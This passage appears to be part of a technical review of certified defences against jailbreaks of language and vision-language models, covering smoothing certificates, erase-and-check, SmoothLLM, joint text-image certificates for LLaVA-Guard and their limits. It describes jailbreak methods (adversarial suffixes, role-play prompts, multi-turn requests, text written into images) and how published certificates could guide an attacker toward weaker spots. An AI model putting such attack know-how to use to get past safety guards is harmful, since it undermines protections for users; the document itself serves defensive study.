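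Feature-Space Smoothing provides a bound of that kind, so a developer might try to combine it with a harm vote over noisy features. The vote would then need to cover every feature movement within the bound. At present, this would require too much noise. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.57 can be 0.93 apart. Even if 99% of the votes were harmless, certifying that distance would take a noise level of 0.40 on every feature. For a vector of 768 numbers, the noise would be about 11 times as long as the feature vector itself, leaving the language model almost no usable information about the image.

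## Certifying text and image changes together

The certificates for harm votes and image features cover only changes to the image. A certificate that also covers text edits needs a different kind of noise and a single proof for both inputs.

### Noise for text

Gaussian noise doesn't suit text because token numbers are arbitrary. Tokens 5,000 and 5,001, for example, may be unrelated words. Defenders instead delete tokens, mask them or replace them with random ones.

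Suppose a system masks each token with probability $\beta$, and an attacker replaces $d$ tokens. A noisy copy of the attacked text can match a noisy copy of the original only if the mask hides all $d$ replaced tokens, which happens with probability $\beta^d$. In the worst case, every other copy gets the wrong label. If a share $p$ of the original's noisy copies gets the right label, the share after the attack is therefore at least:

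$$p_{\text{adv}} \ge p - (1 - \beta^d)$$

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives this bound and shows that no better bound can be derived from $p$ alone. The bound weakens much faster than the one for images. With $\beta = 0.25$ and a perfect $p$ of 1, the guaranteed share is 25% after one replaced token, 6% after two and 1.6% after three, so a majority vote can't certify a single replacement. Masking 90% of the tokens would allow a majority vote to certify up to six replacements, but would leave the model only a tenth of the text. Random replacement gives at least as good a bound as masking for the same $p$, though the two bounds are almost equal with a vocabulary of normal size.

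### What the guarantees for text assume

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a defense against attacks that add up to $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful request. The system deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to $d$, without using noise or sampling. A safety filter checks the full text and every shortened version, and the system blocks the request if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions is the original request, so the system catches the attacked request at least as reliably as the filter catches the original.

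This guarantee assumes that the attacker only adds tokens and the filter recognizes the original request as harmful. Other versions of the method cover tokens inserted elsewhere but need more checks. Kumar and colleagues call running time the main limitation and report that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the system erases more tokens. If a filter had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each version of a safe request, checking 21 versions would block about 19% of safe requests.

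SmoothLLM, a 2023 method from Alexander Robey's group, changes random characters in $N$ copies of the prompt, collects a reply to each and goes with the majority. If each copy leads to a refusal with probability $a$, the probability that the vote refuses is:

$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, a^t (1-a)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, this is 95% when $a$ is 0.7 but only 15% when $a$ is 0.3. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) explains that for $a$ to be large, the attack must stop working once at least $k$ of its characters change. Many computer-optimized strings are that fragile, but an attacker can look for text that isn't, so the formula doesn't certify robustness to every text within a budget.

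A successor has the same limitation. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, damage each copy of the prompt and then repair it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it. They prove that the vote refuses with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ if each copy leads to a refusal with probability:

$$a \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{2N}}$$

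For ten copies and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound requires $a$ to be at least 0.89. The paper calls the bound tight, but the exact formula above shows that 0.70 is enough. More importantly, the theorem doesn't show that $a$ stays high when an attacker chooses the text. When a language model rewrote jailbreaks to beat the defended system, it succeeded 22% of the time on Vicuna and 16% on GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with 60% and 40% against SmoothLLM. The repair step therefore helps, but the guarantee doesn't rule out the attacks that still succeed.

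Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, do aim for a certificate over all texts within a budget. Their system shows the model a random $k$ of the $n$ tokens in the user's text and takes a vote. It assumes that an attacker can't touch the system prompt or chat template, and it needs a model fine-tuned on partly hidden prompts. If the attacker replaces $R$ tokens, the probability that none of them is visible in a given copy is:

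$$P_0 = \binom{n-R}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The rule in the paper's algorithm is too lenient. It grants a certificate when $p$ is above $1 - P_0$, but a majority is guaranteed to survive the attack only when $p$ is above $1.5 - P_0$. In a text of ten tokens with five visible in each copy, one replaced token appears in half the copies, so $P_0$ is 0.5 and the algorithm certifies any majority. If 60% of the copies originally led to refusals and the replaced token prevents refusal in every copy that shows it, between 10% and 50% of the copies still lead to refusals, so refusal no longer has a majority. The measured results don't depend on this rule, including the fall in the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%.

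Chen and colleagues certify a detector, a language model instructed to label requests safe or unsafe. With GPT-4o as the detector, random replacement noise and a million noisy copies per request, they certified robustness to an average of 2.02 replaced tokens. In the team's annotations, removing about three key tokens was enough, on average, to make these requests harmless. A correct detector should then change its label, so certifying against many more replacements would make little sense. The certificates don't cover inserted or deleted tokens, except where the system sets aside padding that an attacker's suffix can replace.

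### Testing the assumptions with rephrased requests

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of such defences against jailbreaks written in fluent language, such as role-play scenarios. These prompts have no added string to erase and still make sense after a few typing errors. The team ran 100 of them, taken from over 40 public sources, on six open models. Besides erase-and-check and SmoothLLM, they tested three single-prompt defences that have no formal guarantee against jailbreaks: filling in masked words, voting over paraphrases, and blocking improbable text. Four models refused every prompt without any defence, so the averages depend mostly on Phi-4 and Granite 4.1:

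| Defence | Attack success, Phi-4 | Attack success, Granite 4.1 | Average, six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Filling in masked words | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Voting over paraphrases | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Blocking improbable text | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

Other results from Pratap and colleagues cast doubt on their conclusion that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe. With erase-and-check, the attack success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11%, but erase-and-check only blocks requests, so it can't cause a harmful reply. Random variation in the replies or differences in the test setup must explain that rise, and could also explain much of the 14-point rise for Phi-4.

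The team predicted the erase-and-check result from the method's assumption, which makes it more convincing. The average success rate was the same whether the system erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the text. The theorem still holds for added suffixes, but it doesn't apply to a request whose harmful meaning runs through the whole text. A request spread over several messages is even harder to catch. In four-turn conversations, with a monitor checking for harm, the four models that had refused every single prompt gave harmful answers 5% to 76% of the time.

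### Why separate certificates do not combine

Delattre and colleagues show that a certificate for up to $d$ changed tokens and a separate certificate for image changes up to some radius cannot, in general, be combined into a guarantee against both changes at once. Their argument uses the likelihood ratio, the factor by which an attack makes a given noisy copy more likely. As in the proof for images alone, the worst classifier gives the right label only to the copies with the lowest ratios. With noise on both inputs, the ratio for a text-image pair is the text ratio multiplied by the image ratio. How far the noise can move the image before this classifier changes its label therefore depends on the noisy text paired with it, so separate cut-offs for text and image cannot describe the classifier.

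Their counterexample has two possible noisy texts, with likelihood ratios of 1 and some much larger number. Those values can't occur together, because the ratios must average 1 over the original noise, but the argument works with other numbers. Suppose the original text becomes version A 75% of the time and version B 25% of the time, and the attacked text does the reverse. The ratios are then 1/3 and 3. Let the image noise level be 1, the image change 1, and the share of copies correctly labelled unsafe 90%. The worst-case shares after each attack are:

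| What the attacker changes | Lowest possible share labelled unsafe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| Text only | 70% |
| Image only | 61% |
| Text and image | 42% |

Each separate certificate is valid for a majority vote, yet the two changes together can overturn the vote.

### One cut-off for both inputs

The joint certificate of Delattre and colleagues adds independent noise to the two inputs: random replacement for text and Gaussian noise for the image. It then finds the worst classifier for the combined noise. Let $x_1$ be the original text, $x_1'$ the attacked text, $z_1$ a noisy text, $\gamma_1(z_1)$ its likelihood ratio, $\sigma$ the image noise level and $r$ the L2 size of the image change. If the worst classifier labels a pair unsafe whenever its joint ratio is at most $t$, the cut-off for the image, measured in units of $\sigma$ along the direction of the attack, is:

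$$c(z_1) = \frac{r^2/2 + \sigma^2\big(\log t - \log \gamma_1(z_1)\big)}{\sigma r}$$

A noisy text that the attack makes more likely has a larger $\gamma_1$ and so a lower cut-off. In the example, the worst classifier labels version A unsafe unless noise has moved the image more than 2.50 in the attacker's direction, but for version B the limit is only 0.30. The value of $t$ comes from the votes on the original input:

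$$\sum_{z_1} P(z_1 \mid x_1)\, \Phi\big(c(z_1)\big) = p$$

This equation adds up the unsafe labels over all noisy texts and sets the total equal to the share $p$ that the tester measured. In practice the tester uses a Clopper-Pearson lower bound for $p$. Text noise alone produces only a few distinct likelihood ratios, so a single cut-off usually can't match $p$ exactly. Gaussian noise spreads the joint ratios out continuously, so exactly one $t$ solves the equation, which a computer can find by repeatedly halving an interval.

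Keeping the same classifier, the tester then calculates its score on the attacked input:

$$V(x_1') = \sum_{z_1} P(z_1 \mid x_1')\, \Phi\!\left(c(z_1) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

The text attack changes how often each noisy text appears, and the image attack shifts the distribution of noisy images by $r/\sigma$ towards the cut-off. For the example, this gives $0.25 \times \Phi(1.50) + 0.75 \times \Phi(-0.70)$, or about 0.42.

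The final step is to find the lowest $V$ over every text edit in the budget. With random replacement, $V$ depends only on how many tokens the attacker changes, so one calculation covers every choice of words. To handle added tokens, the method pads each prompt to a fixed length with blank tokens and treats an addition as the replacement of a blank. The input is certified for $d$ tokens and an image change of $r$ if the lowest $V$ is above a decision threshold $\tau$, which would be $0.5$ for a majority vote.

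### The experiment on LLaVA-Guard

Delattre and colleagues certified LLaVA-Guard, a guard model that reads an image, a text and a written safety policy. They wanted inputs that are unsafe only in combination, such as the caption "Look how many people love you" next to certain pictures. They took memes from the public Hateful Memes collection, removed the writing from the pictures with an image editor, and kept the 400 image-text pairs that the guard labelled unsafe together but safe separately.

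A denoiser cleaned each noisy image before the guard saw it. In the main test, the attacker could add tokens to the end of the text, and the noise replaced each token in that region with probability 0.25. The team used 10,000 noisy copies per input and accepted a 1% chance of error for each. These are the average results:

| Method | Image radius | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the image only | 3.99 | 0 |
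| Noise on the text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Noise on both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The image radius of 3.76 applies when the attacker adds a single token, so the joint figures don't describe one guarantee. The averages also cover only 100 pairs, chosen because text-only or joint noise certified at least one changed token. If no other pairs among the 400 met this condition, the joint text budget averaged over all 400 would be about 0.8 tokens.

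With an image change of 0.5 and three added tokens, the method certified 38% of inputs at a noise level of 0.5 and 36% at a noise level of 1. With five or more added tokens, it certified almost no inputs, even when the image barely changed. The number of samples partly explains this limit. Even if the guard flags all 10,000 copies, the lower bound on $p$ is 0.99954, which is enough to certify at most five tokens at a replacement rate of 0.25.

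At higher replacement rates, the method certifies fewer inputs but with larger text budgets. At a rate of 0.1, it certified 82% of inputs, with an average budget of 2.29 tokens. When noise replaced every token in the suffix region, it certified 41% with a budget of 8 tokens, because none of the attacker's text in that region reached the guard. All the percentages in this comparison are multiples of one seventeenth, so it may cover as few as 17 inputs.

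Certificates were much smaller when the attacker could replace any token in the text, partly because the noise then damages the request itself. The average budget fell to 1.02 tokens with text noise alone and 0.33 with joint noise. With a replacement rate of 0.25 and no image noise, the guard's accuracy fell from 100% to 32%, compared with 95% when only the suffix region was noisy.

On MM-SafetyBench, the test covered just the 126 of 1,680 samples (7.5%) that were unsafe only when text and image were combined. For those, the average text budget was 3.62 tokens and the average image radius was 3.37, so the method isn't limited to memes.

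Certification took about 500 seconds per input on an H100 GPU, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone, because the standard version repeats the sampling for several text budgets. The joint formula itself adds less than a second. Certifying a thousand inputs this way would take about 139 GPU-hours. A faster version that samples once took 44 seconds per input but lowered the average radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the text budget from 1.48 to 1.23.

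### A decision threshold of 0.000046

All these certificates use a threshold of $\tau = 0.000046$, so the smoothed guard labels an input unsafe if LLaVA-Guard would flag more than about one in 22,000 noisy copies of it. With a majority vote, the text certificates would disappear, since changing one token can lower the share of copies guaranteed to be flagged to about 25%.

The low threshold also enlarges the image radius, because the formula subtracts $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, which is −3.91. At a noise level of 1, with no change to the text, the radii are:

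| Share of noisy copies flagged | Radius with a majority vote | Radius with the low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1.58 |
| 10% | None | 2.63 |
| 50% | None | 3.91 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 5.19 |

An input that the guard flags in only half its noisy copies therefore gets a radius of 3.91, nearly the average of 3.99 reported for image noise alone. That average must come from the higher noise level, since at a level of 0.5 the radius is at most 3.61 even when the guard flags all 10,000 noisy copies.

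Delattre and colleagues call the threshold conservative because an attacker must push the share of noisy copies that are flagged almost to zero. They optimized the added text and the image together, within the certified budgets, and report about 74% for the "safe" label, compared with the 99.995% needed to break the certificate. Given that comparison, the 74% appears to be the average share of noisy copies labelled safe, which would have been enough for the attacker to win a majority vote.

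The number comes from Chen and colleagues, who drew 100,000 noisy copies of each of a set of ordinary chat prompts. When their detector flagged no copy of a prompt, they could conclude with 99% confidence that its flag rate was at most:

$$1 - 0.01^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.000046$$

They used the same prompts to choose the threshold, and they caution that this doesn't establish a false-alarm rate for new prompts. Their detector was also a text model instructed to label unclear requests safe. The result gives little reason to expect LLaVA-Guard to make as few mistakes on noisy images.

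On false alarms, Delattre and colleagues report only that Gaussian noise alone did not produce "unsafe" labels. They give no false-alarm rate for safe text-image pairs under the joint noise. This is a serious omission, because even if a guard mistakenly flags only one in 1,000 noisy copies of a holiday photograph, that rate is about 20 times the threshold, and the smoothed guard would label the photograph unsafe.

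Their 10,000 samples also can't confirm that an input is safe. If the guard flags none of them, the 99% upper confidence limit on the flag rate is 0.00046, ten times the threshold. An attacked input with a flag rate just above the threshold would produce no flags 63% of the time. A live system would need about 100,000 samples to reduce that to 1%, and safe queries need all of them. Even at the fastest reported speed, that takes over seven minutes per query.

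Delattre and colleagues expect other thresholds to give similar results, because the radius changes in only one direction as $\tau$ rises. For text, the size of the change matters more. Chen and colleagues recalculated their own certificates for replaced tokens at a replacement rate of 0.1:

| Threshold | Average certified tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.63 |
| 0.001 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 |
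| 0.5 | 0 |

### MMCert and subsampling

Wang, Fu and colleagues present *MMCert* (2024) as the first certified defence for models with several kinds of input. The system randomly selects a few basic elements from each input, such as pixels or words, and runs the model on the selection. It repeats this many times and takes a vote among the predictions. A selection without any altered element gives the same prediction as before the attack, so the attack cannot change the result of the vote if such selections are common enough. The certificate holds against an attacker who adds, deletes or modifies a limited number of elements in each input. *MMCert* does well when the evidence is spread over many elements, and it clearly outperformed a version of an earlier method, randomized ablation, that was extended to several inputs.

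The two joint certificates cover different image attacks. *MMCert* allows unlimited changes to a few elements, while the L2 budget of Delattre and colleagues allows small changes to every pixel.

Delattre and colleagues tested subsampling in the style of *MMCert* on about 100 of their pairs. On average, LLaVA-Guard flagged only 12% of the selections that kept half the words and image patches, and 3.3% of those that kept a tenth. A hateful combination may depend on one word and one part of the picture, and a random selection often leaves out one of them.

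After subsampling, reportedly none of the 100 inputs exceeded the certification threshold. That threshold can't be 0.000046, since the averages are hundreds of times higher, so the two methods were apparently tested against different thresholds. Subsampling would probably still have done badly with the lower one. When half the elements are visible, one altered element appears in half the selections, so a certificate requires the guard to flag more than 50% of those selections. The guard flagged 12% on average, so at most 24 of the 100 inputs could meet that requirement.

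## What a certified radius covers

Smoothing certificates for images usually give a radius in L2 distance, while most papers on jailbreak images give their budgets in L-infinity distance. Comparing the two requires a conversion, and the result depends on details that papers often leave out.

### Converting L2 into L-infinity

Let $d$ be the number of colour values in an image. If an attacker changes no value by more than $\epsilon$, the L2 size of the change is at most $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$, and it reaches that limit when every value changes by the full $\epsilon$. A certificate with L2 radius $R$ therefore covers every L-infinity attack up to:

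$$\epsilon = \frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so changing every value by 16/255, the smallest budget in the bounded attacks on MiniGPT-4, gives an L2 distance of about 24. The largest radius that 10,000 runs can certify at a noise level of 0.5 is 1.6, which covers all L-infinity attacks only up to a budget of about 1/255. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports an average radius of 0.455 for CLIP's features, which converts to 0.3/255. Even the radius of 3.76 that Delattre and colleagues report with their very low decision threshold converts to only 2.5/255.

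An L2 certificate covers larger changes if they affect only a few values. A radius of 1.6 allows a change of 16 steps to any 650 of the image's 150,528 values. It doesn't allow a single pixel to go from black to white, which is an L2 change of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73.

Carlini's group broke undefended models with average L2 changes of 0.86 to 3.91, about the same size as the best certified radii. Attacks that use a whole L-infinity budget make L2 changes much larger than those radii.

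### Image size, pixel scale and where the noise goes

The figure of 1/255 assumes pixel values from 0 to 1, an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and noise added to the same image that the attacker changes. The size alone makes a large difference:

| Image size | L2 size of a 16/255 change to every value | L-infinity budget covered by an L2 radius of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 3.5 | 7.4/255 |
| 224 by 224 | 24 | 1.05/255 |
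| 336 by 336 | 37 | 0.70/255 |
| 672 by 672 | 73 | 0.35/255 |

Seferis and colleagues don't state the resolution or pixel scale in their LLaVA 1.6 experiment, or whether they add the noise before resizing. LLaVA's usual encoder reads 336-by-336-pixel images, and LLaVA 1.6 can split larger images into several tiles of that size. The third or fourth row may therefore fit that experiment better than the second. Both rows give less than one step out of 255, so the certificate wouldn't cover every way of changing all the values by one step.

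The size of a certified radius depends on the pixel scale, because encoders rescale the colours before processing an image. CLIP subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides the result by about 0.27. If a developer adds the noise after this step, a radius of 1.6 corresponds to 0.43 on the original scale, or a change of 0.28/255 to each colour value when spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image.

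Resizing can increase the certified L2 radius without increasing the L-infinity coverage. Suppose a system shrinks a 448 by 448 image to 224 by 224 by averaging each block of four pixels. Averaging at least halves the L2 size of any change, so a radius of 1.6 on the small image guarantees a radius of at least 3.2 on the large one. But $\sqrt{d}$ is also twice as large for the large image, so the L-infinity coverage is still 1.05/255.

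If the developer adds the noise before shrinking the image, the averaging that shrinks it also halves the noise. A noise level of 1.0 on the large image then affects the model as much as 0.5 on the small one. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) attributes the idea of using more noise on larger images to Cohen and colleagues. The extra noise keeps the L-infinity coverage from shrinking as resolution rises, but doesn't increase it.

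### Why another kind of noise doesn't solve the problem

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might give similar guarantees for other distances. In 2020, two groups independently found that such guarantees are severely limited for L-infinity distance.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise drawn independently for each value from the same symmetric distribution. Their proof uses a classifier that adds up all the values in the image and picks a label according to whether the total is above some limit. An attacker who raises every value by $\epsilon$ raises the total by $d\epsilon$. The noise partly cancels out in the sum, so its standard deviation there is only $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Measured against the noise, the attack has a strength of:

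$$\frac{d\,\epsilon}{\sigma\sqrt{d}} = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon}{\sigma}$$

For a fixed noise level and vote share, the largest certifiable $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. As in the L2 proof, the votes alone can't rule out a worst-case classifier.

For a family of distributions that includes Gaussian and Laplace noise, Kumar and colleagues proved a tighter limit. With two labels and a share $p$ of votes for the winner, it is:

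$$\epsilon \le \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{1-p}}$$

With 10,000 unanimous votes, a noise level of 0.5 and a 224 by 224 image, no noise distribution in the family can certify a radius larger than about 3.5/255. Gaussian noise already certifies 1.05/255, so another distribution could improve on it by a factor of at most about 3.4. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the shape of the noise also had almost no effect on the base classifier's accuracy at a given noise level.

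Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered any noise distribution, including those where the noise in different pixels is correlated. They proved that if noise protects every possible classifier against a fixed L-infinity budget, its variance must grow in proportion to $d$ in at least 99% of the pixel values. They conclude that smoothing can do little better than certifying an L2 radius and dividing it by $\sqrt{d}$.

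Certifying a jailbreak budget of 16/255 on a 224 by 224 image with 10,000 unanimous votes would require Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 7.6, more than seven times the range from black to white. The model could still refuse a harmful written request, but the noise would hide almost all of the picture. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the same certificate would take about $10^{131}$ unanimous votes.

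*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extends the $1/\sqrt{d}$ limit to all smoothing methods that use only the probability of a correct vote, and suggests collecting more information about the base model. A later method, double sampling, does this by also measuring the votes under a second noise distribution, which requires extra computation. The 2023 review says that researchers had studied the problem's theory in depth but done little to solve it.

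Another approach reduces the number of dimensions. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split an image into two smaller images with $m$ and $n$ values and smooth each one separately. Their upper limit on the L2 radius falls in proportion to:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad m + n = d$$

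With two equal halves, this is $2\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{d}$, so the method improves the constant but not the rate. The paper reports substantial gains in accuracy and certified L2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But even if the certified radius grew by the full factor of 2.8, the L-infinity coverage in the example would rise only from about 1/255 to 3/255.

### Why small radii don't reach content-based attacks

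Suppose an attacker writes a request in white on a black picture, using 500 pixels. The L2 distance from the blank picture is $\sqrt{1500}$, or about 39. A certified radius of 1.6 around the blank picture covers the same writing only if its pixel values differ from the background by at most about 10 out of 255.

A tester can instead certify that the model refuses a picture that already contains the request, but the certificate covers only near-copies of that picture. Moving the words one pixel sideways might switch 100 pixels between black and white, a distance of about 17. A different font or a paraphrase would usually change even more pixels.

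Certifying a much larger radius could be wrong in some cases. An L2 radius of 24, enough to cover every 16/255 attack, would also cover switching any 197 pixels between black and white. That is enough to replace a short word in small type, which can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. If the user's text only says to follow the instructions in the picture, no correct system can have a certificate that covers both the harmless and harmful versions.

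### Certificates for geometric changes

Rotating or shifting a picture can change most of its pixels, but a few numbers describe the whole change. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) names several methods that use this. DeepG and GeoRobust describe rotations, shifts and similar changes with explicit formulas, while TSS applies random transformations and bounds the probability of each label.

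For rotation, smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the angle instead of the pixels. If the random angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and 90% of the votes are harmless, the usual formula gives a radius of $10 \times 1.28$, or about 13 degrees. Only the angle varies, so no factor of $\sqrt{d}$ reduces the radius. A rotated image has to be fitted back onto the pixel grid, so rotating it twice isn't exactly the same as rotating it once by the total angle. A sound certificate has to allow for the difference.

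A certificate for rotation could show that a model keeps refusing a known jailbreak picture when someone tilts it. It wouldn't cover a new picture, and it would cover an attacker who both tilts the picture and changes its pixels only if the proof treats the two changes together.

### Certificates for changes in meaning

Yang and colleagues (ICML 2026) certify robustness to changes described in words, such as making an object more triangular. Their method applies to classifiers like CLIP, not to models that write replies.

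The user supplies two descriptions, for example "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their embeddings span a plane. The method splits the image's embedding into a part in this plane, of length $r$, and a remainder $z_\perp$ at right angles to it. It then rotates the part in the plane towards the second description and leaves the remainder alone:

$$\gamma(\varphi) = r\,(\cos\varphi\; e_1 + \sin\varphi\; e_2) + z_\perp$$

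Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular directions in the plane and $\varphi$ is the angle. At each angle, the current label's lead over a rival is:

$$m(\varphi) = A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C$$

The constants $A$, $B$ and $C$ come from the embeddings. The label can change only where a lead reaches zero, and the method calculates those angles exactly, without sampling. For instance, if $A$ is 0.10, $B$ is −0.20 and $C$ is 0.02, the lead reaches zero at about 32 degrees. In one of the paper's examples, CLIP keeps the label "gyoza" for the first 77% of the path towards "triangular" and then switches to "samosa".

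This is an exact result about a single curve of embeddings. The embedding of a real photograph of triangular gyoza may not lie on that curve, and some points on the curve may not match any picture. Yang and colleagues therefore give a second guarantee for all embeddings within a distance $\Delta$ of the curve. It requires the top label's lead over each other label to be more than $\Delta$ times the distance between the two labels' embeddings.

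That condition is hard to meet. All the embeddings have length 1, so the lead can't exceed the distance between the labels' embeddings, and the guarantee is impossible if $\Delta$ is 1 or more. Yang and colleagues assume that $\Delta$ is at least as large as the distance between any matching image and text. Matching pairs in CLIP commonly have a cosine similarity of only around 0.3, which corresponds to a distance of about 1.2. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee becomes conservative when image and text embeddings are far apart, but they leave the choice of $\Delta$ to the user and don't estimate it from real images.

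To test the curve, they compared it with sequences of pictures that gradually show the change, and measured the difference in the share of the path where the label stays the same. For generated pictures, the average difference was between 0% and 9.6%, depending on the dataset and the type of change. For real photographs, it was often small but reached 26.8% for changes of viewpoint in aircraft pictures. They used CLIP, the model under test, to order the real photographs, so that comparison isn't fully independent of the model.

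A developer could use this method to study an image guard that compares pictures with descriptions of safe and unsafe content. It might show that the guard stops recognizing a weapon as the picture becomes more like a cartoon. But an attacker doesn't have to change the picture in the way the developer chose, so the result is more useful for finding weaknesses than for ruling out attacks.

### Do certificates make a system more secure?

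In an ICML 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. One of their objections is that a certificate doesn't show that an input is clean or that its label is correct.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) demonstrated the problem with real attacks in *Breaking certified defenses*. They made large changes to images while keeping them natural-looking, which moved the images deep into the region of a wrong label. The certified classifiers then mislabelled the images and produced strong certificates for the wrong labels. Ghiasi and colleagues note that the certificates were valid, because nearby images got the same wrong label. A jailbreaker would have an easier task, since the picture doesn't need to look natural.

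Much of this objection disappears when an evaluation uses harmful written requests. The tester chooses the pictures, so they know the pictures are unaltered. They also know that the model should refuse, so a certificate for "harmless" certifies the right outcome, apart from the judge's mistakes. When the harm depends on the picture, even the tester may not know the right answer. Seferis and colleagues found that the pairs of requests and pictures in MM-SafetyBench were often ambiguous.

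In live use, a large certified radius doesn't show that an input is safe. If a smoothed guard with a noise level of 0.5 labels an attacker's picture safe in all of 1,000 votes, the picture gets a radius of 1.23, the same as an ordinary holiday photograph with unanimous votes. The radius means that similar pictures would also pass, which doesn't help the defender. A certificate from the evaluation does protect the system if the submitted picture lies within the radius of a certified original, but the live system usually has no original to compare it with. Cullen and colleagues argue that only the absence of a certificate is reliable enough to act on. That suggests a live guard should refuse or review inputs with close votes, and should not trust inputs because they have large radii.

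Another objection is that certificates can help attackers. A certified radius shows where a successful attack can't be, so an attacker can skip that region. Cullen, Liu and Montague (2023) used this idea to build an attack in *Et Tu Certifications*. It found the smallest successful changes to an input 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the changes by more than 10%.

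This advantage matters less for jailbreaks, where an attacker rarely needs the smallest change. Someone willing to make an L2 change of 24 gains little from knowing that changes below 1.6 won't work. The bigger risk is that an attacker can infer the vote share from the radius. At a noise level of 0.5, a radius of 0.64 corresponds to a lower bound of 90% on the harmless share, and 0.60 corresponds to 88.5%. If a live system returned a radius with every answer, an attacker could try many small changes and keep those that lowered it. Cullen and colleagues recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A developer could follow that advice by withholding the radius for each query, and still publish average results from an evaluation.

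Their third concern is false confidence. People may take a "guarantee" to cover all attacks and neglect other defences. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but think that the way researchers present certificates makes complacency likely. They also argue that even if certificates are currently meant for technical users, other people will rely on them and may not understand their limits. They support these claims mainly by reasoning and by comparison with privacy guarantees, not with measurements of how certificates change developers' behaviour.

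The concern is plausible for jailbreaks because the certified changes are much smaller than those in published attacks. Delattre and colleagues also warn that people could misread certificates as complete safety guarantees. Cullen and colleagues want researchers to explain the size of a guarantee in terms users can interpret. "The smoothed system's harmless verdict holds for any change of up to 1/255 per colour value, with the text fixed" is much harder to misread than "provably robust to jailbreaks".

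## Statistical bounds over a described set of attacks

A tester can estimate an upper bound on how often a model fails on attacks drawn at random from a precisely described population. This is a middle option between testing particular attacks and proving that no attack within a budget can work. The tester writes a recipe for generating attacks, such as placing one of 100 harmful requests, in one of 50 fonts, on one of 1,000 background photographs, then draws attacks from it at random, counts the harmful replies and calculates a confidence bound on the failure rate.

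This method needs no reference image or distance, so unlike certified radii, it can cover content-based attacks. It also takes little compute, since a sample of 1,000 replies covers the whole population of attacks, while a smoothing certificate can use that many for a single request. But the bound applies to an average, so a model can meet it and still fail every time on some of the attacks.

### What a clean test shows

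Suppose $n$ independent trials produce no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate $p$ is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 1,000 sampled attacks succeeds, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the success rate is 0.3% at 95% confidence. If the true rate is that high, an attacker who draws another 1,000 attacks from the same population succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.997^{1000}$, or 95%. This probability equals the confidence level because the bound is the rate at which 1,000 attacks would include at least one success 95% of the time. To show with the same confidence that such an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the tester would need about 58,000 trials with no successful attack.

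| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a model with a 0.1% failure rate passes | Success of an attacker with 100 random tries, at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 37% | 26% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Below 0.01% | 3% |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that tests that find no failures are good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones. A tester needs 458 trials without a failure to shift the odds tenfold in favour of a 0.5% failure rate over a 1% rate. The same shift in favour of a 0.005% rate over a 0.01% rate takes about 46,000 such trials. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review has 2,100 items.

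### Populations that researchers have tested

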